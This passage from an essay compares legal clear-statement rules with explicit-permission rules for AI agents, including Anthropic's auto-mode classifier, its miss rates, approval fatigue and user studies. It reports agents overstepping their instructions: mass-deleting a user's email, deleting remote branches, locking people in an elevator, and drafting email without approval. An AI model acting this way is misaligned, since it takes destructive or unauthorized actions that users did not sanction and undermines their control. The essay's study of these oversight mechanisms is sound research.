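The founder can answer a question in ten seconds, while Congress can take years to correct a court. This speed removes most of the unfairness of a clear-statement rule, because the principal rarely has to wait long for what it wanted. It also strengthens Elhauge's argument for choosing the reading that prompts a response, since the principal will nearly always respond.

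But a long list of acts that need explicit permission could protect people less than a short one, because people who answer too many questions stop reading them. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial steps could train them to approve everything automatically. In the example, each extra question about temporary files would make the founder's answer about the interviews less reliable.

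An approval must also match what the agent finally does. A user might approve a $500 payment to a supplier, and the agent might then correct the invoice and prepare to send $5,000. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, designed a system that ties each permission to one fully specified action and lets the agent use it only once. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. The test used a small demonstration program for financial transfers, so it shows that the design can work, but not that it would be secure in a bank. The system also cannot tell whether the recorded instruction is what the user wanted.

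A deeper difference is that the values a developer protects do not come from a constitution. A developer can ignore Manning's objection that judges draw values too loosely from the Constitution, because the developer is free to choose its own rules. OpenAI wrote its Spec and can change any part of it, as it did with the part on side effects, even though it has likened the document to a written constitution together with case law.

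The values therefore have to come from the interests of the people involved. A principal can waive a rule that exists to protect the principal, so the founder may throw away the company's own interviews. If the rule exists to protect someone else, as with the partner's server, a clear instruction from the principal is often not enough. American courts seldom have to draw this distinction when they apply clear-statement rules, because Congress usually has the power to do what the courts want it to state clearly.

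The argument from silence is weaker too, because it depends on drafters knowing the rule. Most people who type a request to an agent don't know which words the agent requires. A founder who doesn't mention the interviews may just have forgotten they existed.

### An agent that interprets its own powers

Gorsuch compared the president to a mine manager who borrowed on the owners' credit. In that example, an independent court decided whether the manager had authority to do so. An AI agent usually decides for itself whether it has authority, while working on a task that the authority would help it finish. Barrett's babysitter did the same when she chose the amusement park.

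Some evidence suggests that language models tend to read rules broadly. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five openly available models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. When a narrow reading of a rule, similar to textualism, and a broad reading based on purpose gave opposite answers, all five models sided with the broad reading more often overall without guidance, though the tendency varied by rule.

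They also describe a conversation in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the model locked a couple inside the elevator for their own safety. An ordinary clear-statement rule would have required the model to keep the doors open, since the laws don't mention confining people.

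The experiment is only indirect evidence about agents. Reading an instruction broadly makes a model more careful if the instruction calls for caution, but less careful if it says to clear things out. The models in the experiment were also judging replies rather than deciding what to delete, and they are much weaker than current models.

The same researchers tested whether canons make models more consistent. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases. For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, the researchers told the models to follow one of twelve interpretive strategies, ten of them based on specific canons. On each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

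Naming a canon therefore seems to help models agree, at least with the rules that need it most. But models can agree and still be wrong. If five models all read "clear out" broadly, they would all delete the interviews. A developer would also need a good reason for choosing a canon, which raises the same arguments about values that judges have.

An agent can also lose an explicit instruction. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction apparently dropped out when the agent condensed the contents to fit its working memory. It began deleting her email, and she had to run to her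 computer to stop it. Unlike a court, which can always reread the statute, an agent may no longer have the instruction it is supposed to interpret.

In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) concludes that the system surrounding an agent should decide whether a new action is permitted. She worries about agents that pursue a legitimate goal through workarounds nobody authorized, and she would require fresh authorization whenever the task changes materially. Yue's agent could not have deleted anything if the email program itself had required her approval. Someone still has to define a material change, and a program can detect a deletion much more easily than a broken promise.

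### The categories that survive

The case for requiring explicit instruction is strongest when an agent would undo finished work, for much the same reason that the presumption against retroactivity was among the best supported of the legal rules. A later correction does little good once the only copy is gone. The rule should cover only what the agent cannot restore, so the agent would not need special permission to delete a file that has a reliable backup.

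Giving up the principal's protections could also call for explicit instruction. An agent asked to "make logging in easier" should not turn off two-factor login. The argument for requiring explicit instruction is stronger here than in the state immunity cases, because states can defend themselves in Congress, while a person whose account has been left unprotected may not find out until the money has been stolen.

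Accepting binding terms could still call for explicit instruction, but under a looser rule. A spending limit can authorize many purchases without the principal naming each one, as in the overnight mail example. But setting a price limit doesn't alert the principal that a contract renews every year or takes away the right to sue, so the agent should mention such terms before accepting them.

Access controls should be the main way to keep an agent from acting outside its assigned environment. If the agent has no password for the live site, nobody has to interpret whether its instructions allow it to work there. When the agent needs broad access to do its job, requiring explicit permission to leave its usual environment is a reasonable second safeguard.

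For promises to others, only the softer test from *Dion* is justified, because a stricter rule would make the founder repeat a decision that was already clear from an earlier message.

Explicit instruction is not enough for the remaining two categories. Changing a system that someone else runs requires that person's permission, or an arrangement that already gives the principal control. No instruction, however worded, should be enough to authorize clearly illegal acts. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* that in high-stakes settings such as government, agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law and should refuse illegal orders. They think this matters especially where legal immunities make it hard to hold officials accountable afterward.

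Acts of doubtful legality are harder, since an agent that refused whenever it had a doubt would be of little use in a regulated business. The agent can first look for a clearly lawful way to do the job, as a court using the avoidance canon looks for a reading that avoids serious constitutional doubts. If it can't find a clearly lawful way, it should explain the doubt and ask the principal. The answer will establish what the principal wants, but it won't make the act legal, so the agent may still have to refuse.

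## How explicit-permission rules have worked in AI agents

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, operates under something close to a clear-statement rule. It edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it originally asked for approval before most of these actions. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews risky actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous and unauthorized.

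### "Clean up my branches"

The classifier decides whether the user authorized an action, not whether the action would help. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A user who writes "clean up my branches" (separate versions of a project) has not authorized the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction to fix anything.

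Anthropic adapted some of its examples from a log of its own incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up "old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

The default list has more than twenty blocks, in four groups:

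- destroying or leaking data, such as mass-deleting cloud storage or sending internal files outside
- weakening security, such as turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- crossing trust boundaries, such as running code from an unfamiliar source or searching for usable passwords
- bypassing review or affecting other people, such as changing a shared system or a job the agent didn't create

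A few exceptions let routine work continue. The agent may install software packages the project already lists, log in by standard methods, and upload work to the branch it is using.

Under Anthropic's instructions for configuring auto mode, a message lifts a block only if it "directly and specifically describes the exact action". "Clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. This requirement is as strict as the super-strong rules for state immunity. The block on leaking data is stricter still, because no instruction lifts it in auto mode.

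Some blocks also specify what the user must name to lift them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an agent may put live personal data in the description of a code change only if the user has named both the data and the recipient. Anthropic has loosened other rules. In March the agent could not upload work directly to a project's main branch, but now it can by default. *Atascadero* instead made the Court's standard stricter, and *Dellmuth* applied that standard to a law Congress had passed ten years before *Atascadero*. A user who runs into a changed rule, by contrast, can rephrase the request in seconds.

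### What the classifier missed

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The company then tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. Employees had refused these actions or someone had flagged them later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

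The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick check with instructions to block when in doubt. It missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which would be about 42 wrongful blocks in a session with 500 ordinary actions. The second stage reasons about the actions the first has flagged, which would cut the wrongful blocks in that session to two but lets more overreach through.

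In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but took a vague request as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. Sometimes it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Its instructions required explicit words, but in these cases it accepted evidence of what the user probably wanted. Scalia made much the same complaint in *Landgraf* about Stevens's search for Congress's intent.

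*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate far above Anthropic's.

Automated reviewers can do better when someone has stated the permission clearly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether eight set-ups followed the stated authorization in 160 cases. Two got every case right. The other six failed in different ways, and one allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. A good reviewer can evidently follow a clear permission, so it may be harder to notice when nobody has given one.

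### People reviewing the same commands

Few human reviewers are careful enough to make a 17% miss rate look bad by comparison. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

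The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they stopped. Both missed the other 110. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than most users to be careful. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the test did not include the kind of ambiguous requests that the classifier had handled poorly in March.

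Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each had caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work.

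Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests except the two by outside researchers. It published the August results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most individual and team plans. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approval fatigue

The decline from 17% to 5% is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, consider this fatigue a core weakness of approving actions one at a time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the problem and concludes that asking more often can weaken protection.

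The testers' results show how this could happen. Suppose one system asks about every action, and its tired user catches 5% of the dangerous ones. Another asks rarely and refers only 60% of the dangerous actions to its user, but that user is fresh and catches 17% of those referred. The second system stops about 10% of all dangerous actions, twice the first system's share.

Permission requests are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

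### Rules that people write in advance

Standing rules should reduce the number of permission requests, and people can write them before they are tired. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a scripted agent through an imaginary day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

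People in the first group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person, including all seven that overreached. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the system asked |
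|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Review by a model | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. They also did worse than review by a model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

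People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The legislators in *Landgraf* similarly agreed to disagree about pending cases and left the question for later.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for people who could not foresee what the agent would do, because a "never" rule on deletion might have blocked something they needed. In the private-information category, both actions overreached, so "never" would have blocked nothing they needed, but 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask".

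It is less clear why this group approved so much of what the agent asked for. Part of the reason may be that the more cautious people banned some actions outright, leaving the others to answer the requests, but counting every banned action as a refusal still gives an approval rate of 58%. Writing rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data cannot confirm this, though people in all three groups reported feeling in control.

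The study covered one short imaginary day with no real money at stake. Yan later added people to the standing-rules group without random assignment, but the gap was similar in the original random sample, at 25.0 points. The analysis of how actions came to run was exploratory. The rules were also crude, with only four broad categories, and more specific ones might have worked better.

In Yan's study, people asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, all described in plain language, and seven of them overreached. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones.

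### A click and a statement

A permission request can obtain consent without a considered statement, because the agent writes the words and the principal only has to click, whereas a clear-statement rule requires the principal to write them, as Congress did when it overrode *Atascadero*. Auto mode requires specific instructions, which is closer to the legal model because a user who types "force-push this branch" has at least thought of force-pushing. But people can write or approve explicit language without much thought, which is the weakness in the argument that clear-statement rules make Congress deliberate.

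People seem to think harder about some requests than others. Anthropic found that by August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of individual permission requests but rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Users may have rejected many of those plans because they were poor rather than dangerous, but they must have read them to find fault with them. Users also decide on a plan while they are still thinking about the task as a whole.

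### What users want from permissions

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Nearly half of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, which is hard to believe given the results with paid testers. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most wanted finer control over agents' actions and a lasting record of them. About 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer, but only 23% ruled out deletion altogether.

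Several interviewees distinguished what they had permitted from what they had intended. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent also changed others. Agents have also treated routine instructions as permission for harmful acts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, from tests and real use, in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions.

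A refusal can be as ambiguous as a permission. A user who stops an agent from opening a password file may be objecting to that step alone or to anything that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues want systems to let users say which they mean.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to interrupt users constantly or to rely on automatic review that users could not easily see or control. In one test, Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", which should have required an explicit decision from the user, but it created a harmless email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

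Another approach is to predict what users would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed 205 people about sharing data and built a model that predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy. That may be accurate enough for sharing a seat preference with an airline, but not medical records. Salerno and colleagues also warn that users may approve repeated requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a model that learns from those approvals could keep granting access that users approved carelessly.

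Yan's proposal avoids some of this danger. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could suggest a rule for that person alone and ask the user to confirm it. It could also show examples of what a rule would cover before the user accepts it. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which would leave the user with fewer requests to review.
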